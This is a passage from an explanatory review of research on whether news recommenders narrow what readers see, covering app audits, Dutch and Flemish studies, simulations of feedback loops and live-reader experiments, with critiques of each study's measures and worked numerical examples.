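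Readers' clicks were more concentrated by category than an equal number of their recommendations, by 0.082 on the Herfindahl index (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.101). The largest category's share was also 6.9 percentage points higher for clicks. Park doesn't give the two index values, but if the index rose from 0.300 for recommendations to 0.382 for clicks, for example, the equivalent number of equal categories would fall from 3.3 to 2.6. This narrowing is noticeable but much smaller than in the raw figures.

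Park also reports a large mismatch between the categories that readers clicked and those the app recommended. The count-matched Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.471, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. This number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two small samples from the same list will also differ by chance. For example, two stories drawn at random from a long list spread evenly over four categories will be in different categories three times out of four, and each such pair has a divergence of 1. These chance differences shrink with more clicks but don't disappear at five or ten. Comparing two random samples of each user's recommendations would show how much of the 0.471 is due to chance.

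Readers don't always choose a narrower range of stories than they are shown. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, clicks were spread more evenly across sections than the stories people saw. Holzleitner and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all sections have equal shares and close to 1 when one section dominates. On the page without personalisation, the index was 0.650 for the stories people saw and 0.552 for those they opened. On the personalised page, it was 0.615 and 0.542.

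These figures combine all readers, so they could hide narrow reading by individuals, and they leave out stories placed by editors. But they are a reason not to treat the concentration in Park's app as a general rule about readers.

### Is the recommender or the reader to blame?

In the audit, the app recommended a wider mix of stories than people opened. The logs don't establish that readers, rather than the recommender, were responsible for this difference, mainly because they don't show what readers saw. Park knows which stories were on a reader's list on a given day, but not when the app produced the list, so some clicks may have come before the recommendations. The logs also don't record whether the reader scrolled to a recommended story. Aftenposten's log, by contrast, counted a story as shown only if it had appeared on the reader's screen.

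The headline sections are a bigger gap in the evidence, because nearly two-thirds of clicks happened there and the log doesn't include the stories they displayed. Two very different apps could have produced the same clicks. In one, the headline sections offer the same mix as the recommendations, and readers strongly prefer one category. In the other, readers have no preference, but 85% of the stories in the headline sections belong to one category, which makes up 37% of the stories everywhere else. If readers of the second app opened stories at random, that category's share of clicks would be

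0.654 × 85% + 0.346 × 37% = 68%

which is almost exactly the 69% that Park observed. The 85% is invented, but nothing in the audit rules it out. In the first app the narrowing comes from readers, and in the second it comes from whoever or whatever fills the headline sections.

The recommendation list is unlikely to be the main cause of narrow reading in this app, because it contained few of the stories that people opened. But the audit is observational, so it can't show what people would have read without the list. It also covers only one app, which Park doesn't name, and the proportions could be quite different in an app that opens on a personalised feed.

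The audit provides no evidence about political bubbles either, because Park measured categories and publishers, not viewpoints. For example, the data can't show whether people choose more partisan stories than they are offered, a question researchers have asked about Google Search.

To find out what narrows the range of stories that readers click, researchers would need the app to log which stories appeared on the screen in each section, and when. They could then compare each click with the stories that the reader passed over in the same section, as Microsoft's log allows for its front page. If clicks were more concentrated than the stories displayed around them, readers or the layout would be narrowing the range; otherwise, the cause would be the selection of stories displayed.

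A publisher who wanted to broaden what people read in this app could influence far more clicks by changing the headline sections than by changing the recommendation list.

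## Dutch and Flemish news sites: do recommendations narrow compared with editors, and over time?

We can't tell from the mobile app's logs what its readers would have seen without a recommender. To study this, researchers have compared recommended stories with editors' picks, and a reader's current recommendations with the same reader's past ones. The main earlier studies found little narrowing in either comparison. At a Dutch newspaper, simulated recommendations were about as varied as the editors' choices. On two western European news sites, recommendations became slightly less varied during a new reader's first weeks. But the first result depends on an odd measure of variety, and the second comes from an observational study, which can't fully separate the recommender's influence from changes in the reader's own habits.

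### The recommendation box at de Volkskrant

Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, used data from de Volkskrant, a Dutch quality newspaper whose website displayed a box of recommended articles next to each story. They took 1,000 articles published between 19 and 26 September 2016 and worked out which three stories, from a pool of 21,973, each of seven methods would put in the box:

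- **Editors:** the stories that the newspaper's staff had picked.
- **Popularity:** the stories with the most readers overall.
- **Collaborative, current article:** stories that other readers of the same article had also read.
- **Text-based, current article:** stories whose content resembles the article on the page.
- **Collaborative, reading history:** stories that people with a similar reading history had read.
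- **Text-based, reading history:** stories whose content resembles everything the reader has opened.
- **Random:** any three stories from the pool.

For the two methods that need a reading history, the researchers used the tracked histories of 500 randomly chosen users. The recommendations were simulated, so nobody saw or clicked them.

Most measures of variety record only whether two stories are in the same category. Möller and colleagues wanted a measure that puts international relations closer to national politics than to biology. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, to describe each article as a mixture of 50 topics. They then placed the topics on a two-dimensional map, so that two articles are far apart if their topics are. They also calculated distances between the articles' newspaper sections, tags and tone, and measured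 how close each article was to a list of political words.

The table gives the average distance between each recommended story and the article on the page. The last column is Shannon entropy over the newspaper's sections.

| Method | Topic distance | Section distance | Tag distance | Section entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 91.3 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Popularity | 95.6 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
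| Collaborative, current article | 90.0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Text-based, current article | 94.4 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Collaborative, reading history | 116.0 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Text-based, reading history | 96.2 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Random | 114.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The researchers conclude that all the methods produced fairly diverse recommendations, about as diverse as the editors', and that using reading histories can substantially increase topic diversity. Most of the differences are small. Topic distances have standard deviations of 55 to 68, so the three-point difference between the editors and text matching on the current article is negligible. The largest increase over the editors, 25 points for collaborative filtering with reading histories, is about 0.4 standard deviations.

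Reading history made a clear difference only in the collaborative system. The text-based system with reading history, the closest to what critics fear, was about as diverse in topic as the editors' selection but had the lowest tag distance of all.

One figure in the table looks wrong. The popularity method has a section distance of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.00, which means its recommendations were in the same section as each of 1,000 different articles. If the method gives everyone the same three stories, that is possible only if all 1,000 articles come from one section. Perhaps the researchers picked the most popular stories within each section, but that is not the method they describe.

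### How reading history can raise variety

Suppose a reader opens an article about the Dutch cabinet. A collaborative system that uses only this article recommends what its other readers opened, which is more stories about the cabinet. A system that uses the reader's whole history finds people with similar habits, who may also read about cycling and novels. It recommends a cycling story and a book review, which are much further from the original article.

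In *Avoiding the Filter Bubble*, Goethals makes a similar case for systems that learn from readers' collective behaviour. Someone who reads about electric vehicles may go on to politics, travel or Formula One, and the system can learn these transitions and use them to recommend stories to other readers.

But distance from the current article is a poor guide to whether a reader's news is narrowing. If someone who almost always reads about football opens a story about the cabinet, a recommender that suggests three football stories will get a high topic distance, even though this is the "more of the same" that critics complain about. A recommender that suggests three more political stories will get a low score, although politics is less familiar to this reader. To test the critics' claim, the researchers would have had to measure each recommendation's distance from the reader's past reading.

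The entropy column suggests that the collaborative system's advantage isn't only an effect of this measure, because the system also spread its recommendations most evenly over the newspaper's sections. It even beat random selection. Random selection reproduces the mix of the pool, so a method that favours smaller sections can spread its recommendations more evenly. For example, if 60% of the stories were national news, three random picks would include at least two national stories about 65% of the time.

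### Editors as the baseline

Möller and colleagues could compare the algorithms with editors' own choices, which few studies can do. The editors often recommended stories from the same section as the article on the page, and their choices had the lowest section entropy of the seven methods.

That makes sense for a box beside an article, where an editor usually looks for related stories. A front-page editor has to cover the day's news for everybody, so an algorithm can match the first editor and still be much narrower than the second. The study shows that algorithms need not be narrower than editors at recommending what to read next, but it doesn't show how a personalised front page would compare with one arranged by hand.

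All seven methods, including random selection, had an average distance of 0.79 or 0.80 from the political words, which was the measure of political content, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The researchers infer that the methods don't differ in how much political news they include. But if the measure gives nearly every article the same score, it would struggle to detect a difference. The researchers deliberately left out viewpoints because a single newspaper offers a limited range of them.

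### What one set of recommendations can't show

A simulation of one box at one moment also leaves out the feedback loop, as Möller and colleagues point out. They found that the recommenders under-represented the "long tail", the many small subjects that few people read about. If a recommender learns from clicks on its own recommendations, a small shortfall can grow.

For example, suppose niche subjects make up 20% of a site's stories, and each time the recommender updates, it gives them 90% of their previous share. After one update they have 18%, and someone studying a single set of recommendations would probably dismiss the difference. After ten updates they have about 7%. The researchers suggest deliberately over-representing small categories. In one version, a category with share *p* gets a weight based on 1 − *p*, so a category with 5% of the stories gets a weight of 0.95 and one with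 50% gets 0.5.

They also describe a second way that narrowing could build up. Each set of recommendations might look varied on its own, but if the reader always picked the most agreeable story, the recommender would learn from those picks and its later sets would become narrower.

Designers often include a few random stories among the recommendations, both to keep readers interested and to let the system learn, and this can limit the narrowing. Möller and colleagues give the example of somebody who first uses a site during the football World Cup and reads only sport for a while. If the system then recommended only sport, it would never learn that this person cares more about economics. Whether variety falls over time depends on whether the narrowing or the random stories have the stronger effect, and the researchers call for tests on working sites over several months.

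### Narrower reading without a recommender

Even if variety does fall over several months, the recommender may not be responsible. The clearest example is Nikkei, one of Japan's largest newspaper companies, whose online service had no recommender in 2017. In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018) followed 1,037 people who joined the service in May 2017 and compared what they read on 1–10 June with what they read on 6–15 July.

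The researchers grouped articles by their readers instead of their text. They linked two articles if at least 62% of the less popular one's readers had also read the other. An algorithm then divided the network into clusters of closely linked articles, and the researchers calculated the entropy of each person's reading over these clusters.

Average entropy fell about 14%, from 0.718 in June to 0.619 in July, a statistically significant drop. If Nikkei had introduced a recommender in mid-June, it would have been easy to attribute the drop to it.

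Entropy rose for 355 of the readers, about a third. Compared with the 355 whose entropy fell most, this group was younger, included more women, and read more about politics, North Korea and the stock market. Those whose reading narrowed were more interested in specific industries and companies, and in a famous player of shogi, a Japanese board game.

However, the size of the fall is doubtful. The networks covered only 17,233 of about 70,000 articles, so many people's scores probably rest on a handful of clicks, and entropy is lower when there are fewer clicks. For a reader equally interested in three clusters, the expected entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.78 after four clicks and 0.67 after three. Reading three articles in July instead of four would lower this reader's score by 0.11, slightly more than the whole decline that Sonoda and colleagues found, without any change in taste.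 New subscribers may well read less once the novelty wears off. Park's count matching would remove this effect, but the Nikkei analysis did nothing similar.

Sonoda and colleagues also simulated how Nikkei's readers might behave with a recommender. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 3.63 to 1.21 with text-based recommendations, to 1.50 with none, and to 2.80 with collaborative filtering. This fits the Dutch result, in which collaborative filtering with reading histories produced the most variety. But the model assumed that readers' preference for their favourite subjects grew every time they read about them, so variety would tend to fall with or without a recommender.

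### Separating the recommender from everything else

In *How should we measure filter bubbles?*, Michiels and colleagues (2023) proposed a regression model to analyse aggregated, anonymised data from two western European news websites whose recommenders relied on collaborative filtering. To their knowledge, no earlier study had followed real users of a news website to see whether their recommendations became less varied.

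A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with each of several factors when the others stay the same. A simplified version for this question, with invented numbers, could be:

V = a + b × w + c × S + e

Here V is the variety of the stories recommended to a reader in a given week, *a* is the reader's usual level, *w* is the number of weeks since the reader signed up, S is the variety of the stories the site published that week, and *e* is whatever the other terms don't explain. Critics claim that *b* is negative.

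1. Suppose the estimates are b = −0.03 and c = 0.8.
2. A reader signs up in an ordinary week, when S is 3.0. Four weeks later there is an election, politics crowds out other news, and S drops to 2.4.
3. The reader's recommendations lose 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 of their variety with time on the site, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 because of the election.
4. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 0.60 and attributes all of it to the recommender. The regression attributes only 0.12 to time on the site.

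To estimate *b*, researchers need readers who signed up at different times, so that in election week they can compare new readers with those who joined months earlier. If everybody had signed up on the same day, it would be very hard to distinguish a steady effect of time on the site from a steady change in the news.

Changes in readers' own tastes are harder to account for. Controlling for the variety of each reader's recent clicks would remove the feedback loop from the estimate, because those clicks depend partly on what the recommender offered, and would make the recommender look harmless. Without that control, a reader who lost interest in politics for private reasons would count as evidence against the recommender. A comparison group without personalised recommendations avoids both problems, because both groups' tastes drift but only one group's recommendations change in response.

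Michiels and colleagues found that the topics recommended to new users became slightly less varied during their first weeks on the site, but found no evidence that political variety fell. They also concluded that their model's results were more reliable and easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

The timing of the decrease may reflect how a recommender adapts to new readers. It has no data on a new reader, so it has to begin with stories of general interest. As clicks arrive, it can tailor its choices, and variety falls. Once it can estimate the reader's interests reasonably well, there is less reason for variety to keep falling. This is milder than the endless spiral that "filter bubble" suggests. But newcomers may also settle into habits of their own, as Nikkei's seem to have done without a recommender, and that could produce the same pattern.

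The finding on politics is weaker than it may sound, since finding no evidence of a decrease doesn't show that there was none. Averages can also hide differences between readers. An average fall of 0.05 could mean that every reader lost 0.05, or that one in ten lost 0.5 and the rest lost nothing. The second case would matter far more to anyone worried about filter bubbles.

Bart Goethals, one of the paper's co-authors, writes for Froomle, a company that builds recommenders for publishers. In *Avoiding the Filter Bubble*, an article on Froomle's website, he describes the 2023 work as the company's own research and states that filter bubbles "are not an inevitable consequence of personalization". Froomle has an interest in this conclusion, although the study did report some narrowing, which a vendor would presumably have preferred not to find. A replication by researchers with no stake in the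 result would still be useful.

### Newer evidence

More recent work on live sites has mostly compared groups of readers over a few weeks, so it is better evidence of how personalised and ordinary pages differ than of what happens over a year. Simulations such as the one by Wang and colleagues run for many more rounds, but with artificial clicks.

At Aftenposten, the half of subscribers who got personalised news saw a more varied mix than the other half. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decrease that Michiels and colleagues found in 2023, because that decrease was among newcomers, whom Holzleitner and colleagues left out. They included only people who had subscribed for at least two months, so that the recommender had enough history to work with. The test was also short and the personalisation light, so it can't rule out a slower decline or one under heavier personalisation.

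Heavier personalisation can certainly produce narrow lists. NU.nl, a large Dutch news site, uses a text-based recommender for part of its homepage. Its editors worried that readers would miss the broader range of news. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, report that in January 2025, before any correction for variety, the most common result was a list of five stories that covered only two of the site's six topics. About 40% of lists were like this. (Verachtert, who works for the media company DPG Media, also co-wrote the 2023 study.)

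At two topics out of six, the NU.nl lists may be only a little narrower than a random selection, because some topics have far more stories than others and two were sometimes empty. If the pool were 50% general news, 30% sport, 12% culture and 8% economy, five stories picked at random would cover 2.6 topics on average. The researchers don't report how many topics the editors' own picks covered. Editors also choose the first eight stories in the main homepage list, and the recommender fills only positions 9 to 13 and may not repeat the editors' choices. A football fan with five football stories in those positions is still offered the same top eight as everyone else.

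The best recent evidence of narrowing comes from an experiment on a Danish tabloid's website during the 2022 general election, reported in *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024). It compared 63,721 readers who got personalised recommendations with 16,051 who didn't. The personalised group saw softer news and less varied topics, politicians and issues. The effects were statistically significant but small.

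This result is stronger evidence about cause than the 2023 study, because both groups lived through the same campaign and only one had the recommender. Einarsson and colleagues also found that part of the effect was indirect. The recommender reordered the stories, which changed what people read, and that in turn changed what they saw. They warn that even small effects can matter if they systematically give some kinds of politicians more exposure, and that a newsroom would find this hard to notice.

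## Simulated readers: what happens when a recommender learns from similar clicks

Few researchers can follow the same readers of a real news site through dozens of rounds of recommendation, so many simulate the readers instead. They write a program that clicks according to a rule, and let a recommender learn from the clicks. In most of these simulations, the recommendations become narrower or the reading becomes more extreme. These results are good evidence of what recommenders do when clicks follow past interests, but much weaker evidence about real readers, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves and few have checked it against what people choose.

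### The loop, step by step

Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, use a typical version of the loop:

1. Show 500 simulated readers 140 random articles each, record their clicks, and train a first model on the results.
2. Pick a reader at random and recommend five articles.
3. Simulate which of the five the reader clicks, and add this to the data.
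4. If the simulation lets reading change people's preferences, update the reader's preferences.
5. After every 200 visits, retrain the model on all the data so far.

The simulation runs for 40,000 visits, an average of 80 per reader, and the model retrains 200 times.

An invented example shows how such a loop can turn a mild preference into a lopsided slate. A site offers sport and politics. One reader, who has read slightly more about sport, opens 12% of the sport stories on a slate and 10% of the political ones. The recommender sets each topic's share of the next slate to its share of the reader's latest clicks.

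The first slate has 50 stories on each topic, so the reader opens six about sport and five about politics. Sport then gets 6/11, or 55%, of the second slate. The ratio of sport to politics grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after 20 rounds the slate is almost all sport. The table compares this result with the results of two remedies. In one, the recommender fills a fifth of the slate at random, with equal chances for both topics. In the other, a diversity rule limits each topic to 70% of the slate.

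| Rounds of learning | Sport, no remedy | Sport, a fifth random | Sport, 70% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| 5 | 71% | 62% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 70% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% | 70% |

The reader's taste never changes in this example. The slate becomes lopsided because the recommender counts clicks without adjusting for how many stories it showed on each topic. If it divided clicks by stories shown, the click rates would be 12% and 10% in every round, and a slate proportional to those rates would stay at 55% sport.

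More accurate estimates don't always help, though. A recommender that knew both rates exactly and showed only the more popular topic would fill the slate with sport immediately. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a mathematical analysis of loops in which users' interests also change, concludes that a perfectly accurate model often speeds up the drift to extremes. The best remedies it identifies are continuous random exploration and a pool of items that keeps growing. If exploration stops, the loop restarts. If the site in the example stopped showing random stories after round 20, sport would rise from 66% to 83% of the slate in five rounds.

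### Seven recommenders on MIND and Adressa

Wang and colleagues ran a loop of this kind with seven news recommenders for up to about 30 rounds, using the Microsoft and Adresseavisen logs. They used five measures:

- **Categories:** the number of different categories among the 20 stories recommended to each reader.
- **Entropy:** how evenly those 20 stories are spread over the categories.
- **Click repeat rate:** the share of a simulated reader's clicks that go to categories the reader has clicked before.
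- **Network density:** the researchers link readers to the stories they click, and an algorithm divides this network into communities with many internal links. Density is the share of all possible reader–story links inside a community that exist.
- **Community openness:** the number of links that leave a community minus the number that stay inside it, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1.

For most models, categories, entropy and openness fell over the rounds, while density and the repeat rate rose. The table gives the results on MIND.

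| Model | Categories | Entropy | Repeat rate, 20 categories | Repeat rate, 257 subcategories | Density | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 4.56 | 1.25 | 0.982 | 0.890 | 0.0011 | 0.15 |
| Hi-Fi Ark | 4.64 | 1.69 | 0.986 | 0.902 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| TANR | 4.67 | 1.64 | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.0012 | 0.23 |
| NRMS | 5.05 | 1.67 | 0.985 | 0.910 | 0.0015 | 0.34 |
| NPA | 5.11 | 1.69 | 0.983 | 0.888 | 0.0014 | 0.18 |
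| LSTUR | 6.06 | 2.79 | 0.960 | 0.638 | 0.0013 | 0.69 |
| DKN | 7.40 | 2.85 | 0.933 | 0.674 | 0.0005 | 0.93 |

DKN, which draws on a database of facts about the people and things in each story, recommended the most varied stories on both logs. The researchers suggest that these facts lead it to related stories outside a reader's usual subjects. NAML's recommendations were the least varied on both. It treats a story's title, text and category as separate sources, which may focus it on interests the reader has already shown. LSTUR came second in variety on MIND but second to last on Adressa, with 4.22 categories, so a model's rank depends partly on the data.

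Most of the change came in the first ten rounds. For NRMS, the repeat rate levelled off after about 10 to 15 rounds, and the number of categories levelled off between rounds 20 and 30. So the narrowing was limited even in a simulation with no editors and no outside news. This pattern fits the early decrease that Michiels and colleagues found among real newcomers.

Some of the entropy figures are doubtful because they exceed the maximum possible for these lists. An average of 6.06 categories allows an average entropy of at most 2.60 bits, but the paper gives 2.79 for LSTUR. For subcategories, a list of 20 stories can't exceed 4.32 bits, but the paper gives 4.42 for LSTUR and 4.68 for DKN. Either the calculation contains an error or the entropy was calculated from something other than these lists.

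The openness scores also don't fit well with the idea of closed communities. A positive score means that more links leave a community than stay inside it, and the average score was positive for every model. The researchers call a fall in openness "group polarization", but their network records only who clicked which story, so two readers with opposite opinions who read the same articles would belong to the same community.

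### Can a click repeat rate of 0.98 tell models apart?

With only 20 categories, five of the seven models score almost the same on MIND, between 0.982 and 0.986, a difference of four clicks in every thousand. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the ranking of these five could be due to chance.

The rate is also high for readers with no preferences. Suppose a site has ten equally common categories and a reader opens stories at random. After n clicks, the chance that the next click falls in a category the reader has already clicked is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after 10 clicks, 88% after 20 and 98.5% after 40. A rate of 0.98 may therefore mean only that the reader has clicked on a lot of stories. If the simulation adds each round's clicks to the history, the rate will tend to rise over time even if the recommendations don't change.

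Subcategories work better, because a typical history covers few of the 257. Rates by subcategory run from 0.64 to 0.91, and NRMS has the highest, whereas Hi-Fi Ark has the highest by category. Wang and colleagues argue that broad categories show the cocoon more clearly. Broad categories do produce higher rates, but they distinguish less well between recommenders. A better measure would subtract the rate the same reader would get by clicking at random on the same slates.

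The paper also doesn't explain how the simulated readers decided what to click. If they chose stories similar to those in their history, a high repeat rate was built in. If they clicked whatever ranked highest, the rate reflects the recommender's rankings rather than readers' preferences. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of recommender simulations, argues that researchers commonly use such varied methods, and describe them so incompletely, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate.

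### Five remedies

Wang and colleagues tested five ways of limiting the cocoon on NRMS:

- **Random exploration** sometimes recommends a story chosen at random from the pool.
- **Diversity regularisation** penalises the model in training for recommending stories that resemble each other.
- **Long-term attention** stops the model from concentrating on the reader's latest clicks at the expense of older ones.
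- **Community re-ranking** raises the score of stories from communities that are scarce in the list.
- **A community penalty** lowers the score of stories from communities that are common in the list.

Community re-ranking adds γ × (1 − n/L) to a story's score, where n is the number of stories in the list from the same community, L is the length of the list and γ sets the size of the boost. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the list has ten stories. A story with a score of 0.80 from a community with nine stories in the list rises to 0.82, so it is overtaken by a story with a score of 0.70 from a community with one story in the list, which rises to 0.88.

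| NRMS on MIND | Categories | Entropy | Repeat rate | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.05 | 1.67 | 0.985 | 0.34 |
| Random exploration | 5.04 | 1.85 | 0.984 | 0.42 |
| Diversity regularisation | 5.24 | 1.76 | 0.984 | 0.36 |
| Long-term attention | 5.47 | 1.67 | 0.984 | 0.38 |
| Community re-ranking | 5.35 | 2.28 | 0.981 | 0.44 |
| Community penalty | 5.07 | 1.68 | 0.985 | 0.38 |

Re-ranking did best on MIND, where it raised entropy by 37%, but on Adressa it raised entropy by less than 3%. Accuracy measures changed by only about 2%, so variety came with little loss of accuracy in this simulation. The paper describes some findings more favorably than its results support. It attributes the largest gains in categories and openness on MIND to the community penalty, but re-ranking produced larger gains in both. It also describes long-term attention as consistently improving openness,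 but openness fell by 20% on Adressa.

### Political readers built from survey data

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021), in *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, describe an earlier simulation that includes information about opinions, which the MIND simulation lacks. They collected over 900,000 articles from 41 American outlets and gave each article its outlet's political rating, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). From these they selected 40,000 articles on 14 political topics, with 8,000 for each rating.

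The simulated readers were based on nine political types that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, identified in its surveys. Each reader had a table of 70 preferences, one for every combination of topic and political rating. For example, a "devout and diverse" reader might have a preference of 0.82 for very liberal articles on racism and 0.01 for very conservative ones. When the recommender showed an article, the chance of a click was the matching preference plus some random variation. The preferences never changed. The researchers generated 100 readers of each type and recommended 1,000 articles to each reader.

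Liu and colleagues also included an "oracle", a baseline that recommended articles based on every reader's actual preferences. Any narrow reading under the oracle comes from the reader's tastes, and any difference between the oracle and a recommender with the same click rate comes from the recommender's mistakes.

Readers with extreme views clicked more often and got less varied recommendations. "Country first conservatives" opened over 60% of the articles that the personalised systems recommended, and the average rating of those articles was close to +1. The oracle got even higher click rates, but only by recommending more extreme and uniform articles. Mixing in random articles made the recommendations more varied but reduced the click rate.

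The recommenders' mistakes depended on their design. The text-based system favoured topics on which conservatives and liberals use different words. Conservative articles on immigration often contain "illegal" and "alien", while liberal ones tend to use "undocumented", so the system quickly learned which articles a reader would click. It showed country first conservatives an average of 113 more very conservative immigration articles than the oracle did. The collaborative system favoured topics that were popular with everybody, and treated small groups of readers like the larger groups they resembled.

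These mistakes affected readers with mixed views most. Devout and diverse readers lean right on most issues but left on race, welfare and health care, and both systems showed them too few left-leaning articles on those subjects. The collaborative system grouped them with more consistent conservatives. The text-based system made errors because of shared words, such as "baby", which is associated with right-leaning articles on both abortion and health care. In these cases the recommender makes a reader's news more one-sided than the reader wants, which is close to Pariser's original complaint.

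### When reading changes preferences

Zhang and colleagues reused the 40,000 articles and five of the nine types, and added step 4 of the loop. Each time a reader clicked on an article, the program added a constant c to that reader's preference for the article's topic and rating. They compared c = 0, where clicks don't change preferences, with c = 0.03.

With c = 0, every group except the moderate "bystanders" still read increasingly extreme articles. These readers' tastes were fixed, so the change must have come from what the recommender showed them. But the baseline was the initial set of random articles, in which all ratings were equally common. Editors don't choose articles that way, so the result doesn't show that personalised news would be more extreme than an edited page.

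With c = 0.03, reading became even more extreme, and preferences became more extreme too. The change in preferences follows almost directly from the assumptions, because a click can strengthen a preference but nothing weakens one. The measure of a reader's views also adds up the preferences, each multiplied by its rating, without dividing by the total. Suppose someone reads three very liberal articles and one very conservative article each month, all on single topics. The measure moves by 0.03 × (3 × −2 + 1 × 2) = −0.12 a month. After a year it has moved 1.44 points to the left, although the mix of articles hasn't changed.

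Calibration reorders recommendations to match a target mix, in this case the mix in the initial random articles. It slowed the drift among solid liberals and core conservatives but didn't stop it.

### Do the clicking rules match real choices?

All these simulations depend on a rule for which stories readers click. In *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, Hazrati and Ricci point out that no one had shown that any of the proposed rules produces choices close to real ones.

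Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 versions of common rules for simulating which recommended films people choose. One rule always picked the top two recommendations, another picked two at random, and others made a film less likely to be chosen the lower it ranked. The researchers simulated two years of recommendations and choices for 2,461 people who had rated films online, then compared the simulated choices with the films those people had rated highly in the same period.

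No rule suited most people. With one standard collaborative recommender, even the best rule was the closest match for only 25.8% of users. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of genres, its average score was 0.871, compared with 0.850 for choosing at random from the list. The rule that most often picked a film the person had watched that month was the worst match on genre for 43% of users. A simulation can be realistic in one respect and poor in another, so researchers have to decide which matters for their question.

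Simulating users with language models doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues used 25,000 AI agents as customers over 15 rounds of recommendation and retraining, on shopping data from Amazon. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item narrowed the agents' choices less than older systems that score every item. But a language model had written each agent's profile from a real customer's past purchases, so the agents began with a preference for familiar kinds of products, and they had to choose one item from every list. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) sets behaviour even more directly. It instructs simulated users in one prompt to broaden their horizons and in another to rely heavily on the recommender.

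Unrealistic readers can still be useful for testing a recommender. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that a realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender, and proposes testing with deliberately extreme users to reveal the range of things a system might do. Simulating a reader who always picks the most familiar story shows what a system would do to such a person and how well a remedy would protect them, but not how many such people there are.

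### What simulated readers leave out

Liu's and Zhang's simulated readers see only recommendations, whereas real readers also get news elsewhere. In the mobile app that Park audited, only about one click in nine went to a story on the reader's recommendation list. In the example with sport and politics, suppose the reader makes one click in nine on the recommended slate and the rest in a headline section with equal numbers of stories on both topics. If the recommender learns from all the clicks, sport levels off at 55% of the slate instead of climbing to 97%.

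Simulated readers also rarely seek a change of subject after several similar stories, though Wu and colleagues suspect that real readers do. In Zhang's version, they consider all five recommended articles, so position on the page has no effect. They don't face the daily turnover of news either, in which an election or an attack can draw everyone to the same story.

*SIREN* (Bountouridis, Harambam and colleagues, 2019) included several of these features. Its 200 simulated readers choose from up to 40 articles a day, some promoted by editors, some close to their interests and some recommended. Articles lose prominence as they age, and only about 20% of reading comes from recommendations. Over 30 simulated days, two collaborative systems led readers to more little-known and unexpected stories than a most-popular list did, although the stories became less unexpected over time. Readers' interests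 gathered around the main topics under both the collaborative systems and the most-popular list. The simulation's rule that shifts readers' interests towards whatever they read therefore seems to narrow those interests even without personalisation.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used records of Amazon purchases and music listening to simulate people who follow recommendations more or less often. At the end of the simulation, those who followed recommendations more often had sometimes consumed a more varied mix. But each person's variety fell over time under every recommender, and how often they followed recommendations changed the level of variety but not the downward trend. The same simulation could therefore suggest that recommenders broaden choice or narrow it, depending on whether a researcher compares people at the end or tracks each person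 over time.

The trend may again be partly due to the clicking rule. When the simulated people ignored the recommender, 40% of the items they considered came from their own past favourites, 40% were generally popular, and only 20% were picked at random from those new to them. Such people would probably narrow their choices without any recommender, as Nikkei's new subscribers apparently did.

Researchers could test a simulation of news readers by checking whether it reproduces a result from a live site. Aftenposten's experiment is a good candidate because the newspaper has published the weights in its ranking formula, and because subscribers with personalised pages read a more varied mix of stories than subscribers without them. If a simulation using the same formula predicted a narrower mix, its clicking rule would need to change before anyone relied on its forecast for the thirtieth round.

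## Experiments with live readers: changing what they are offered

In a simulation, researchers write the rule for how readers click, but with real readers they can change what a site offers and watch what people do. The few experiments of this kind suggest that readers moderately prefer subjects they already follow, but that a site loses little by offering more variety, as long as it doesn't push subjects readers have no interest in. The evidence is uneven because the most direct test of familiarity had only 166 participants, and the much larger trial at The Washington Post tested a search page rather than a recommender.

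### Feeds with more or fewer familiar stories

In *More of the Same?* (2025), Kasangu, Starke and Trattner ran a test in two sessions with paid participants from the website Prolific:

1. Participants browsed up to 30 recent articles from 15 English-language outlets and bookmarked at least five. The bookmarks became their profile.
2. Two days later, software compared 40 new articles with each person's bookmarks and labelled them "familiar" or "novel".
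3. One group of 81 people got a feed that was 70% familiar and 30% novel. The other group, of 85, got the reverse.
4. Both groups browsed their feeds and answered questions about them.

The paper's abstract describes the two feeds differently, as articles with a cosine similarity to past reading of at least 70% in one group and only 30% in the other. According to the methods section, the percentages are shares of the feed, and the labels come from a score that mixes similarity with freshness:

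score = 0.6 × similarity to bookmarks + 0.4 × freshness bonus

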